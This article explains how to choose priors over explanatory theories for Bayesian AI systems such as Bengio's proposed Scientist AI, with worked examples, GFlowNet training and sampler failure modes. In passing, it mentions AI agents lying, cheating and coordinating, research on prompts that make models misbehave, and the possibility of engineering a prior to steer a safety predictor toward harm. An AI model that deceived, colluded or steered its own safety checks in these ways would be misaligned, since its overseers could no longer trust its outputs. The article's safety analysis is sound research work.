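# Choosing a prior over explanatory theories for AI systems that sample hypotheses

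## Theories, priors and samplers that learn a posterior

Bayesian inference is a method for comparing several explanations of the same data. Each explanation starts with a weight, which rises or falls according to how well the explanation fits later observations. Statisticians have long used the method on problems with a manageable set of explanations. More recently, some AI researchers have proposed using it as the basis for very large systems, in which a neural network would generate theories about the world in proportion to their weights and answer questions by averaging over them. The main example here is Scientist AI, proposed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the nonprofit he launched in 2025. Any such system needs weights for its theories before it has any data, and these can come from several quite different sources.

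### Two explanations for a wet lawn

Suppose someone wakes up and finds the grass wet. Assume for now that either it rained overnight or the sprinkler ran, but not both, and that nothing else could have wet the grass. Each is a *theory*, or *hypothesis*, meaning a candidate explanation that assigns probabilities to the data. A theory can also be an equation, a program or a causal model, and the arithmetic is the same.

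The *prior* is the probability of a theory before seeing the data. In a dry month, it might be 1/4 for rain and 3/4 for the sprinkler. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed data if the theory is true. Suppose rain would wet the grass by the door with probability 0.9, while the sprinkler, which often misses that patch, would wet it with probability 0.6. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.225 for rain and 0.45 for the sprinkler. Dividing each by their sum, 0.675, gives the *posterior*, the probability of each theory after seeing the data, which is 1/3 for rain and 2/3 for the sprinkler. The wet grass is evidence for rain, raising its probability from 1/4 to 1/3, but the sprinkler is still more likely because its prior was higher.

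In general, for a theory $\tau$ and data $D$,

$$P(\tau \mid D) = \frac{P(\tau)\,P(D \mid \tau)}{\sum_{\tau'} P(\tau')\,P(D \mid \tau')}$$

where the sum runs over every theory under consideration.

Now someone asks whether the street is wet too. If it rained, the answer is yes with probability 0.95; if the sprinkler ran, 0.05. A *posterior prediction* averages the two answers, weighted by the posterior: 1/3 × 0.95 + 2/3 × 0.05 = 0.35. A person who had simply settled on the likelier theory would have said 0.05. (If the street does turn out to be wet, the posterior for rain jumps to about 0.90.)

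The gap between 0.35 and 0.05 is harmless when the question is about a street, but it matters in a case that Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* A committee of wise people must judge whether some action will cause harm. Each member holds a different theory of the world. All the theories fit the data equally well, and one of them is correct, but nobody knows which. Averaging amounts to a vote in which each member's vote is weighted by the posterior probability of their theory. A warning from one member then affects the result, whereas a system that had committed itself to a single theory might miss it.

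### Why nobody can list the theories

With two theories, the sum in the formula has two terms. With every theory that anyone could write down, it has far too many to compute. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ different strings of 100 bits, or about a dozen characters of text. Most of these strings are gibberish, but finding the ones that aren't would mean checking them all, which would take a computer about forty trillion years at a billion strings a second.

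It is easy to say how probable wet grass is given rain, but working out how probable rain is given wet grass requires adding up all the other ways grass can get wet, such as snow, sleet and sprinklers, including those not mentioned in the question. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses much the same example.

Markov chain Monte Carlo is an older method that avoids computing the sum by comparing only two theories at a time. It walks randomly from theory to theory and, in the long run, visits each one in proportion to its posterior. But if two good theories are far apart with only bad ones in between, the walk can stay near one of them for a very long time. A new dataset also generally requires a new walk.

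In *amortised inference*, engineers train a neural network once, using a lot of computation, and it then returns approximate posteriors for new data almost immediately. The term comes from accounting. *Amortized Bayesian inference for actigraph time sheet data from mobile devices* (2026) explains that training takes a lot of computation, but the average per dataset is low when spread over all the datasets the network later processes. Commonly, a program repeatedly draws a theory from the prior, simulates data from it, and trains the network to recover the theory from the data. In the lawn example, three quarters of the training examples would be nights when the sprinkler ran. This training builds the prior into the network, so engineers can't simply swap it for another afterwards.

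Ko and Domke (2026) write in *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* that existing amortized inference methods typically handle one fixed model or a narrow family of models, and that extending them often takes retraining. Their own network takes a description of the prior and the likelihood as input, so a single trained network can serve many different models. It was competitive with slower standard methods on their benchmarks. But its output is a Gaussian (bell-shaped) approximation over numerical unknowns, which is very different from a distribution over programs or sentences. Anyone who builds a large sampler of theories should probably expect a change of prior to require another training run.

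The learned sampler mentioned most often in the Scientist AI papers is the *generative flow network*, or GFlowNet. It builds an object piece by piece, such as an equation one symbol at a time, and is trained to produce finished objects in proportion to a reward that the designer specifies. The flow is like water running from the blank page through all the half-built equations to the finished ones. *GFlowState* (2026) restates the central result from 2021, that the network samples in these proportions if the flow into every state equals the flow out of it. If the reward is prior times likelihood, the sampling frequencies are the posterior. In the lawn example, the rewards are 0.225 for rain and 0.45 for the sprinkler, so a perfectly trained GFlowNet would produce the sprinkler twice as often as rain, without anyone having to compute the sum, 0.675. A method that maximised the reward would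 produce the sprinkler every time. Real training only approximates the ideal, and a network can miss a good theory altogether.

### How the question reached AI safety

Bengio sketched the idea in a May 2023 blog post, *AI Scientists*. Even an infinite dataset is compatible with many causal theories unless it includes the results of every possible experiment, and some experiments, such as moving the sun, are impossible to carry out. Ordinary training can leave a network relying implicitly on just one of the compatible theories. If that theory implies that an action is safe and an equally good rival predicts disaster, the system will be confidently wrong. Bengio therefore proposed one network that generates theories according to their posterior, and another, trained with the first as its teacher, that answers questions. People could use the answers to filter the actions of other AI systems,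 rejecting any action whose probability of major harm exceeded some tiny threshold.

This argument depends on the prior more than it may seem to. If two causal theories give the same probability to every observation anyone will ever make, their likelihoods cancel, and the ratio of their posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their priors however much data arrives. So in the kind of case that motivated the proposal, the prior alone determines how the theories' combined probability is divided between them, and therefore how strong the warning is.

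The 2023 post has little on the prior beyond the remark that Bayesian inference favours simpler theories. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (2024), Bengio considered hypotheses that could be computer programs of any size. He suggested a prior proportional to $2^{-L}$, where $L$ is a hypothesis's *description length*, the number of bits needed to write it down in some language. Each extra bit halves a theory's prior weight, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024.

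The post complicates this simple rule in two ways. Theories that humans have already published would get a higher prior probability, because a language that includes an index of the scientific literature can express them by citing the reference. (A reference into a catalogue of a hundred million papers takes 27 bits, far fewer than most theories need when written out in full.) The post also says the prior should favour causal explanations, since they hold up better when somebody intervenes in the world. Both preferences may well be sensible, but neither follows from favouring short theories, so somebody has to choose to put the index in the language and the preference for causal explanations in the prior.

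The 2025 paper describes in detail how Scientist AI would combine a world model, which generates theories to explain data, with an inference machine, which answers questions by approximating the posterior prediction. Neither part would have goals of its own. In this version, the prior of a theory falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to express it, an idea the paper traces to Ray Solomonoff's 1964 work. The paper calls the choice of language an important question and leaves it open. It also reports that GFlowNets had produced causal models in approximate proportion to their posterior, but only in narrow domains and for theories with short descriptions.

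LawZero opened in June 2025 to develop the idea, and in July 2026 its researchers published a formal safety argument, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). The design had changed somewhat and now centres on a *Predictor*, which takes a statement, with or without context, and estimates the posterior probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the output might be 0.05 for the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. The training data would record most human text in the form "this person claimed X", so that the truth of X itself stays *latent*, meaning that it is unobserved but can be inferred.

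The Predictor is paired with an *Explainer*, a network that proposes latent statements relevant to a question. If the question is whether a conjecture follows from some axioms, the Explainer might generate a proof sketch. The Predictor would then assign probabilities to the statements in the sketch, and the system would average over several such attempts. Only the Predictor assigns probabilities, whereas in the 2023 picture the frequency with which a network produced a theory was itself the estimate of the posterior.

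The prior is now part of the definition of the Predictor's target. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues want this prior to be "broad and epistemically neutral". They mention a bias toward short descriptions as an example, along with some formal conditions. They do not plan to start the Predictor from a pretrained language model, although they think experiments that do so could provide useful evidence.

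Much of this is still a plan. The 2026 paper specifies what converting raw text into attributed claims must achieve but gives no finished algorithm, and several of its premises have not yet been tested. Funding is less of an obstacle than it was, since LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany have promised the project up to 300 million Canadian dollars. Most existing "AI scientist" systems instead rank hypotheses by task-specific rules of thumb or experimental scores and do not maintain probabilities over competing hypotheses, according to *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026).

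### Where the weights could come from

Researchers have four main candidates for the prior. A *description-length prior* fixes a code or grammar for writing theories and halves a theory's weight for each additional bit. A *program-length prior* applies that rule to theories written as computer programs, which covers anything a computer can calculate. A *prior learned from past equations* favours new equations built from parts similar to those in a collection of formulas that scientists have used. A *language-model prior* uses either the probability that a pretrained language model assigns to the exact wording of a theory or the number the model outputs when asked how likely the theory is to be true. Those two numbers can differ widely, because the first measures how likely a text is to continue with that wording, which LawZero distinguishes from the probability that a claim is true.

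A good prior has to give the true theory enough weight. A theory with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the data show, and the safety bounds that Bengio and colleagues derived in 2024 all assume that the true theory has a nonzero prior. A program-length prior easily meets this condition because it gives every program some weight, but a true theory with a prior probability of $2^{-1000}$ will still have negligible weight unless the evidence for it is enormous. Priors learned from equations or text are appealing largely because they may put more weight near the kinds of theory that have worked before.

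The prior also has to be computable and quick to compute, because training a GFlowNet requires calculating the prior times the likelihood for many candidate theories. Counting the bits in a theory that is already written down takes almost no computation, and scoring its wording with a language model takes one pass through the model. But no general procedure can find the shortest possible way to express a theory.

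Finally, the prior should not depend on anyone's wishes. In the 2026 design, a hypothesis gains or loses weight according to how well it explains the data, never because people would welcome the results of deploying the predictor. The authors acknowledge that someone could engineer the prior itself to steer the system toward harm, but their argument does not cover that case. A prior based on a bit count is hard to steer this way once the language is fixed, though the choice of language leaves some room for it. With language models, a similar problem can arise without anyone intending it. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a post of September 2026, Bengio points out that these models learn to imitate text written by people with goals, so the patterns they reproduce reflect those goals. The post is about the behaviour of AI agents, and only experiments can settle whether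 the same effect distorts the weight a language model gives to a scientific theory.

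## How far the prior moves the posterior

A description-length prior and a language-model prior could easily disagree about a theory by a factor of a thousand. In some problems, four observations are enough to cancel that disagreement. In others it takes tens of thousands, and for some questions no amount of data reduces it.

### Bayes' rule in bits

When the question is only which of two theories is likelier, the unmanageable sum over all theories cancels. The ratio of the posteriors equals the ratio of the priors times the ratio of the likelihoods, and taking base-2 logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

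$$\log_2\frac{P(\tau_1\mid D)}{P(\tau_2\mid D)} = \log_2\frac{P(\tau_1)}{P(\tau_2)} + \log_2\frac{P(D\mid \tau_1)}{P(D\mid \tau_2)}$$

The first term on the right is the number of *bits of prior advantage* that $\tau_1$ has over $\tau_2$. The second is the evidence, also in bits. One bit from either term doubles the odds. In the lawn example, the prior odds of rain to sprinkler are 1 to 3, or −1.58 bits. Wet grass is 1.5 times as probable under rain as under the sprinkler, which adds 0.58 bits. The total is −1 bit, or odds of 1 to 2, which matches the earlier posterior of 1/3 for rain.

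If the observations are independent, their bits of evidence add up, so the evidence term keeps growing with the data while the prior term stays fixed. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025), in *Bayesian symbolic regression*, conclude that the prior's effect on the posterior vanishes as the data grow without limit, provided no theory has a prior probability of zero. That leaves open how much data is needed in practice.

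### Four numbers from a hidden set

In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum tried a guessing game on human subjects that makes a convenient test case. Someone thinks of a rule that picks out some of the numbers from 1 to 100, then draws four examples at random, with replacement, from the numbers that satisfy it. The examples are 16, 8, 2 and 64. The task is to judge whether 32 also satisfies the rule.

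Consider three theories:

- "powers of two", which has seven members (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64)
- "powers of two except 32", which has six
- "even numbers", which has fifty

A rule with $m$ members gives each draw a probability of $1/m$, so four draws have a probability of $1/m^4$. That is 1 in 2,401 for the powers of two and 1 in 6,250,000 for the even numbers, a ratio of about 2,603 to 1, or 11.3 bits. (*Bayesian concept learning* (Murphy, 2006) gives almost 5,000 to 1 for the same four numbers because it leaves 1 out of the powers of two.) If the rule were "even numbers", it would be a remarkable coincidence for all four draws to be powers of two. "Even numbers" would need a prior advantage of 11.3 bits to be as probable as "powers of two" after these draws, which is hard to justify because the two rules are about equally easy to state.

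"Powers of two except 32" gives the four draws a probability of 1 in 1,296, about 1.85 times what "powers of two" gives them. It fits better because it assigns no probability to 32, which was not drawn, so anyone who went by fit alone would have to prefer it.

The answer here therefore depends on the prior. With equal priors on these two theories, the probability that 32 belongs is 1/(1 + 1.85), or 35%. Now suppose the prior is based on description length, and "except 32" adds 8 bits. (The actual number depends on the description language.) The plain rule then starts 256 to 1 ahead. After the four examples it is still 138 to 1 ahead, and the probability that 32 belongs is 99%. With the same data and likelihoods, changing the prior has moved the answer from "probably not" to "almost certainly".

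As long as 32 never appears, each example gives the exception another $\log_2(7/6)$, or about 0.22 bits. The exception needs 36 examples to make up the 8 bits and move very slightly ahead.

| Examples so far, none of them 32 | Probability that 32 belongs, equal priors | Probability that 32 belongs, 8-bit penalty on the exception |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 35% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 18% | 98% |
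| 20 | 4% | 92% |
| 36 | 0.4% | 50% |
| 50 | 0.04% | 10% |

If 32 does come up, the exception's posterior probability falls to zero and stays there. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023) uses a likelihood for the same game that lets a small share of the examples come from anywhere between 1 and 100. If that share were one in twenty, a single 32 would count about 8 bits against the exception instead of ruling it out.

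Guimerà and Sales-Pardo point out that giving every rule the same weight favors complex models, because they vastly outnumber simple ones. In the number game, eight sets contain the four examples and nothing but powers of two, because 1, 4 and 32 can each be in or out. Under equal priors on those eight, the full set of powers of two gets under 4% of the posterior, while the set containing only the four examples gets 34%. With equal priors on all $2^{100}$ sets of numbers from 1 to 100, 32 and 33 each have about a 48% probability of being in the set, so seeing four powers of two does not lead the learner to favor another power of two.

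Which rules are sensible also depends on what the numbers represent. Murphy gives the example of 1200, 1500, 900 and 1400. The number 400 is more likely than 1183 to belong with them if they come from an arithmetic rule, but less likely if they are healthy cholesterol readings. The prior encodes this background knowledge.

### How much data it takes

The general rule is a division. To overtake a rival, a theory needs roughly

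$$\text{number of observations} \approx \frac{\text{prior disadvantage in bits}}{\text{bits gained per observation}}$$

In the number game the gain per example is constant. Usually it jumps about, with some observations favouring the wrong theory, and the figure to use is the average. If the true theory gives outcome $x$ a probability of $P(x)$ and the rival gives it $Q(x)$, the average gain is

$$\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

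which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

This average varies enormously. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a rival theory that the coin is fair starts 8 bits ahead. Each flip gains the true theory 0.029 bits on average, so it needs about 275 flips to catch up. If the coin lands heads 51% of the time, the gain per flip is a hundred times smaller and the true theory needs about 28,000 flips. A true theory with a prior of $2^{-1000}$, facing a rival with a prior close to 1, needs about 350 observations if each provides as much evidence as a power of two does against "even numbers", and about 3.5 million if each provides as much as a flip of the 51% coin.

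How quickly the data outweighs the prior therefore depends on how differently the theories predict that data. When theories make nearly identical predictions, it takes a lot of data to tell them apart, but it also matters less which one a forecaster uses, as long as the forecasts are about more data of the same kind.

A false theory can also get lucky. Suppose the plain powers of two are the true rule. The chance that 36 draws in a row all miss 32 is $(6/7)^{36}$, or about 1 in 257. This nearly matches the true rule's 256-to-1 head start, and not by coincidence. In general, the chance that a given false theory ever gains a likelihood advantage of $c$ over the true one is at most $1/c$. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) proves a closely related result for a false theory that keeps returning to such an advantage forever. So eight bits of prior advantage protect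 a true theory from any one rival with a probability of at least 255/256. They protect it less well against a thousand rivals, since each has its own chance to get lucky.

No number of observations can raise the probability of a theory that starts at zero, and a prior can assign zero by accident. A traditional way to learn what share of ravens are black is to start with a uniform prior over all shares from 0 to 100%. This spreads the probability over a continuum, so every exact share, including 100%, gets zero. After a thousand black ravens in a row, a learner with this prior gives 99.9% to the next one being black, about 50% to the next thousand all being black, and still exactly zero to the theory that all ravens are black. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) discusses the remedy, which is to put some prior probability on a share of exactly 100%.

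Lin (2025), in *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?*, suggests choosing priors by working backwards from this sort of failure. One starts with a requirement on the posterior, for example that each theory under serious consideration could rise above 1/2 given some possible evidence, and then asks which priors meet it. In Lin's version of the raven problem, the rivals to "all ravens are black" say that the first non-black raven will be number 1, number 2 and so on, each with half the weight of the one before. Each black raven then doubles the odds on the general theory. If that theory starts with a prior of one in a million, it reaches even odds after about twenty black ravens. If its prior is infinitesimal (above zero but smaller than any positive real number), it never does.

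Lin also discusses an old objection, that long-run convergence is irrelevant because in the long run we are all dead. The objection has force against a bare promise of convergence, but less against a count of bits, because we can use the count to work out how long the run has to be. Observing twenty ravens is feasible, but three and a half million coin flips may be too many.

### What a bad prior costs in total

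A Bayesian predictor can make good predictions without first identifying the true theory, and there is a simple limit on how much its prior can worsen them. The limit applies to the predictor's *log loss*, which is $\log_2(1/p)$ bits for each observation, where $p$ is the probability it gave to what actually happened. The loss is 1 bit for an outcome it gave 50%, and 6.6 bits for one it gave 1%. The probabilities it gave to successive observations multiply to give the probability of the whole sequence, so the total loss is the log of one over that probability.

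The proof takes two lines. Let $w_\tau$ be the prior of theory $\tau$, and let $\tau^*$ be the true theory. The probability that the Bayesian predictor gives to a whole sequence $x$ is an average over the theories, $\xi(x) = \sum_\tau w_\tau P(x\mid\tau)$. No term in this sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as the term for the true theory:

$$\xi(x) \ge w_{\tau^*}\,P(x\mid\tau^*)$$

Taking logarithms and changing signs gives

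$$\log_2\frac{1}{\xi(x)} \le \log_2\frac{1}{P(x\mid\tau^*)} + \log_2\frac{1}{w_{\tau^*}}$$

The left side is the predictor's total log loss, and the first term on the right is the log loss of someone who knew the true theory from the start. The predictor's loss therefore exceeds that loss by at most the log of one over the true theory's prior, however long the sequence is and whatever it contains.

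In the earlier example of the plain rule and its exception, the 8-bit penalty gives the exception a prior of 1/257. If the exception is the true rule, the predictor's total excess loss is at most 8.01 bits, 7 of which it incurs by the 36th example. If the plain rule is true, the excess loss never exceeds 0.006 bits. This trade-off seems worthwhile as long as exceptions of this sort are rare.

No predictor can beat the Bayesian average on every theory. *Information-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Modern Machine-Learning* (2025) proves that if another predictor beats it by ten bits or more on certain theories, those theories have a combined prior of at most 1 in 1,024. This guarantee is limited because it is measured by the prior itself, so a person with a strange prior gets the same guarantee about a strange set of theories.

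The bound also requires a nonzero prior on the true theory, as do the safety bounds of Bengio and colleagues. And it limits the total loss but not when that loss occurs. Rathmanner and Hutter note that their own total bounds don't limit the error in any particular prediction beyond the limit on the total. A predictor might do perfectly for ten thousand observations and then lose all 8 bits on the next one, by giving a probability of 1/256 to what happens.

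### Questions that the data never settle

In a slightly different version of the game, the hidden rule applies to all whole numbers, but the examples still come only from numbers between 1 and 100 that fit it. The task is to judge whether 128 fits the rule.

The rules "powers of two" and "powers of two below 100" disagree about whether 128 belongs. Because no example can be above 100, both rules allow the same seven numbers as examples and give every sequence of examples the same probability. Each example therefore provides zero bits of evidence for one rule over the other, and no number of examples can overcome a prior disadvantage. A person who puts an 8-bit penalty on the words "below 100" will say that 128 belongs with probability 99.6%, however many examples they see. A person with equal priors will keep saying 50%, and one who suspects that the game's inventor never thought past 100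 might put the 8-bit penalty on the other rule and keep saying 0.4%.

All three also predict the next example equally well, with identical log losses, so a perfect record of predicting draws from 1 to 100 is no reason to trust any one of them about 128. The rival causal theories behind Bengio's proposal raise the same difficulty about actions that haven't been tried.

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins showed that two people with different priors will come to agree, in a strong sense, about future observations if they see the same data. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) states the condition that each prior must give zero probability only where the other does too. The theorem doesn't guarantee agreement about 128, which will never be observed. A result in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* has the same limit. The theories that hold most of the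 posterior eventually make the same predictions as the true one about what comes next, but they can still disagree about anything that is never observed.

*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) describes settings in which Bayesians disagree permanently even though their starting opinions are compatible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bayesian Epistemology* reports an argument by Gordon Belot that convergence theorems are too strong, because they require people to be fully confident of a success they typically won't have.

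Sometimes the data can't yet distinguish two theories but will later. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of a well-known example, an emerald is "grue" if it is green before 2030 and blue from then on. Every emerald examined so far fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Looking at an emerald in January 2030 will settle the matter, but anyone who needs an answer before then has only the prior to go on. If the prior gives the two theories equal weight, the predicted probability that an emerald will be blue that January is 50%.

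Whether data carry any bits can also depend on how they were collected. So far the examples have been random draws from the hidden set. Suppose instead that somebody picks numbers at random from 1 to 100 and is told whether each one belongs, and that 16, 8, 2 and 64 all get a yes. Each rule that allows all four gives these answers a probability of 1, so the likelihoods are equal and the prior decides. Murphy gives equal prior weights to "powers of two", "even numbers" and "numbers less than 100", so the probability of belonging to the set is 2/3 for 88 and 1/3 for 87. Further examples that fit all three rules would not change those figures. Only a "no", or an example that some of the rules forbid, would change them. Neither sampling assumption fits very well when a system learns from whatever people happened to write down, so its designers have to choose a likelihood as well as a prior.

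### The penalty already in the likelihood

When people say that Bayesian inference favours simple theories, they can mean either that a description-length prior favours theories with shorter descriptions, or that the data favour theories that spread their probability over fewer possibilities. The second effect needs no description-length prior. In the number game, "even numbers" lost 11.3 bits relative to "powers of two" purely because it spread its probability over fifty numbers instead of seven.

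*Model Comparison and Occam's Razor* (MacKay, 2003) gives a more dramatic example, in which the data are −1, 3, 7, 11. One theory is that the sequence starts at some number and adds the same whole number each time. The other is that a cubic formula with fractional coefficients produces each number from the one before. Both theories can fit the data exactly, and the cubic that does so continues with −19.9 and 1043.8.

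MacKay gives the two theories equal priors and calculates how probable each makes the data. If the starting number and the step can each be any integer from −50 to 50, only one of the 10,201 combinations produces the sequence, so the adding theory gives the data a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The cubic theory needs the right starting number and three right fractions, and its probability is about $2.5\times10^{-12}$. The data therefore favor the adding theory by forty million to one, or 25 bits. The exact ratio depends on the ranges MacKay chose for the constants, but the adding theory is favored regardless, because a theory that could have produced many more sequences can't assign as much probability to this one.

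This automatic penalty applies to vague predictions, though, and a long theory can make very precise ones. "Powers of two except 32" takes more words than "powers of two" and still has the higher likelihood. When a theory has arbitrary exceptions tacked on, the likelihood wrongly favors it, and only the prior can counteract that. MacKay's argument that a prior preference for simplicity is unnecessary therefore holds for the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11 but not for the question about 32.

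Whether a given bit of penalty belongs to the prior or the likelihood depends partly on what one calls a theory. If the theory is "start somewhere and keep adding the same number", its likelihood includes a 13.3-bit penalty for not specifying the numbers. If the theory is "start at −1 and keep adding 4", it predicts the data with certainty, so its likelihood is 1, and the prior must include the same 13.3 bits for specifying −1 and 4. The posterior is the same either way, as long as each bit is counted once. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo make a similar point about equations with adjustable constants. When the number of data points $N$ is large, averaging over the possible values of a constant penalizes an equation by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 N$ bits, or 5 bits per constant for a thousand points. This penalty comes from the likelihood, though people often mistake it for a complexity penalty added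 by hand. If the prior also penalizes the equation for the bits needed to write out the fitted values, the constants are penalized twice.

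## How a learned sampler uses the prior and can distort it

The sums so far were exact. When there are too many theories to list, a system has to rely on a trained network instead, and the prior its designers declare may not be the one that shapes its answers. If the network produces theory $\tau$ with frequency $q(\tau)$ given data $D$, its *effective prior* is proportional to $q(\tau)/P(D\mid\tau)$. An exact Bayesian who started with this prior would produce theories with the same frequencies. After perfect training, the effective prior matches the declared one.

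### Building a theory one piece at a time

A GFlowNet starts from a blank state $s_0$. At each state $s$, it samples the next step, such as adding an arrow to a causal graph, from a probability distribution $P_F$ over all possible steps. It finishes when it samples a stop action. The reward is again prior times likelihood, $R(\tau)=P(\tau)\,P(D\mid\tau)$.

There are several ways to train the network toward this reward. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, introduced a loss that compares a whole construction, from blank page to finished theory, with the reward at the end:

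$$\mathcal{L} = \left(\log\frac{Z\,\prod_{t=1}^{n}P_F(s_t\mid s_{t-1})}{R(\tau)\,\prod_{t=1}^{n}P_B(s_{t-1}\mid s_t)}\right)^2$$

$Z$ is a single number that the network learns during training. $P_B$ gives the probabilities of taking the theory apart. The formula includes it because a causal graph can be built in many orders. Text written from left to right can be built in only one order, so for text $P_B$ is 1 and drops out.

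If the loss is zero for every possible construction, then $Z$ times the probability of each construction equals $R(\tau)$ times its probability in reverse. When we sum both sides over all constructions that end in $\tau$, the reverse probabilities sum to 1, which leaves $Z\,q(\tau)=R(\tau)$. The network therefore samples theories in proportion to their reward. Summing this equation over all theories shows that $Z$ is the sum of all the rewards, which nobody could compute directly.

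In the lawn example, a network that starts with $Z=1$ and samples rain and the sprinkler equally often has a loss of 0.64 on rain and 0.01 on the sprinkler (with natural logarithms). Training drives both losses to zero, where $Z=0.675$ and the network samples rain 1/3 of the time and the sprinkler 2/3 of the time.

If the designers multiply every prior weight by 1,000, $Z$ settles at 675 and the frequencies stay the same, so they need to know the prior only up to a constant. But they do need a prior weight for each finished theory, because $R(\tau)$ appears in the loss. By contrast, the simulation-based training described earlier needs draws from the prior but never has to score a theory. The likelihood has to be computable too, and it often isn't. Jain, Deleu and colleagues (2023) point out in *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* that many scientific simulators can generate outcomes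 without giving the probability of any particular outcome.

### A language model as both prior and likelihood

*Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) takes both the prior and the likelihood from a pretrained language model. In one example, a story begins "The cat was hungry" and ends with the cat sleepy and no longer hungry. The hidden text in between might be "She ate a mouse." The prior is the probability the model assigns to this sentence given the opening, and the likelihood is the probability it assigns to the ending given both. The product of the two is easy to compute for a given sentence, but it is hard to sample sentences in proportion to it, because a language model writes from left to right and generates the middle without taking the ending into account.

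The researchers trained a copy of the model with a GFlowNet loss to sample the hidden text. They tested models of up to 6 billion parameters, which are small by today's standards. In the arithmetic task, the hidden text was a series of calculator steps, and the training data were 50 worked demonstrations plus 1,000 problems with answers only. No training problem had more than four numbers.

| Training method | Correct, 3 numbers | Correct, 4 numbers | Correct, 5 numbers |
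|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| Reward maximisation (PPO) | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |
| GFlowNet | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |

In another task, the network wrote ten reasons why a sentence from a film review might be factual or subjective, and the model took a majority vote. With ten labelled examples, this method was 71.4% accurate, compared with 64.3% for supervised fine-tuning. With fifty examples, supervised fine-tuning was slightly more accurate.

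These results show that the sampled text was useful, but not that it followed the posterior. The cleanest test of the sampling was a much simpler task, generating a uniformly random integer from 0 to 100. The original model's outputs were far from uniform, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 3.37, and GFlowNet training cut this to about 0.0001. However, even perfect sampling would only reproduce the model's own posterior, and Hu and colleagues say that their method doesn't change the model's knowledge or its miscalibration.

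Later researchers have mostly extended the method to new tasks. *GFlowPO* (2026) lists applications to mathematics, puzzles and the search for prompts that make a model misbehave, and itself uses GFlowNets to write better prompts. Its prior over prompts changes during training as a memory of earlier attempts fills up, so it is no longer a prior in the strict sense. *Latent Chain-of-Thought for Visual Reasoning* (2025) samples hidden reasoning about images. *FlowRL* (2025) matches a distribution of rewards to stop a reasoning model from settling on a few solutions. This work mainly aims for diverse and correct answers, and a sampler can get better at producing them without getting the prior right. Theoretical work from the same two years addresses the accuracy of the prior more directly.

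### What the network favours on its own

Some networks can't represent the target distribution. In *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025) built pairs of graphs that differ by one edge and gave the two graphs rewards of 0.1 and 0.9. A standard graph network assigned the same probability to adding either edge because it couldn't distinguish their positions. It produced both graphs equally often throughout training, so the 3.2-bit advantage declared in the rewards had no effect. A network that also used the graph that each edge would create learned the right proportions.

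More training can't repair this kind of error. *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) splits the remaining imbalance into a part that the gradient can reduce and a part that small changes to the network's parameters can't affect. The second part doesn't contribute to the gradient, so training can stop while the sampler is still wrong.

A learned sampler can also retain biases from the model it starts from. In the random-integer test, reward maximisation taught the model to produce valid numbers but left the skew from pretraining in place, because rewarding all valid numbers equally gives no incentive to shift probability among them. The GFlowNet loss penalises the skew and nearly removed it, but the test had only about a hundred possible answers. In a space too large to explore fully, a sampler initialised from a language model will probably keep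 some of that model's preferences, whatever prior its designers specify.

Training rules can also add a preference beyond the one in the prior. *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (2026) describes a network that infers programs step by step. Its algorithm takes a prior over programs as input, but it also picks each program's length by multiplying the error by a penalty factor for every step. Unless the designers allow for that penalty when they set the prior, short programs get an extra advantage.

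### Theories the sampler never visits

In his 2024 post, Bengio divides the possible errors of a learned posterior into three kinds: slightly wrong probabilities, *spurious modes* (bad theories that the network treats as plausible) and *missing modes* (theories with a high posterior probability that the network almost never produces). Further training can fix slightly wrong probabilities. Spurious modes tend to make a safety system too cautious, but they are easy to catch because the network keeps producing the bad theory, so training can check it against the data. Bengio considers missing modes the really dangerous kind, since the missing theory may be the one that predicts harm.

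Missing a hypothesis is dangerous partly because the training loss can still look excellent. Suppose a neighbour's hose is a third possible cause of the wet grass, with a reward of 0.325. The rewards now add up to 1, so the hose should get 32.5% of the samples. But the network produces it only once in a billion samples and otherwise gives rain and the sprinkler their old frequencies, with $Z=0.675$. The loss on rain and the sprinkler is practically zero. The loss on the hose is about 400, but if training uses the network's own samples, this adds only 0.0000004 to the average loss. The best clue is that $Z$ is 0.675 instead of 1, but in a real problem nobody knows what $Z$ should be.

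The 2026 theory makes the condition precise. Let $q$ be the network's distribution, $p$ the true posterior and $\mathcal{L}$ the average loss in the formula above. For trajectory balance, its bound amounts to

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\;\le\; c\,\sqrt{C\,\mathcal{L}}$$

where $c$ is at most 2. $C$ measures how badly the training samples neglect the constructions on which the network and the target disagree. In the hose example, $C$ is about 500 million. If training never samples such a construction at all, $C$ is infinite and the bound says nothing, however small the loss.

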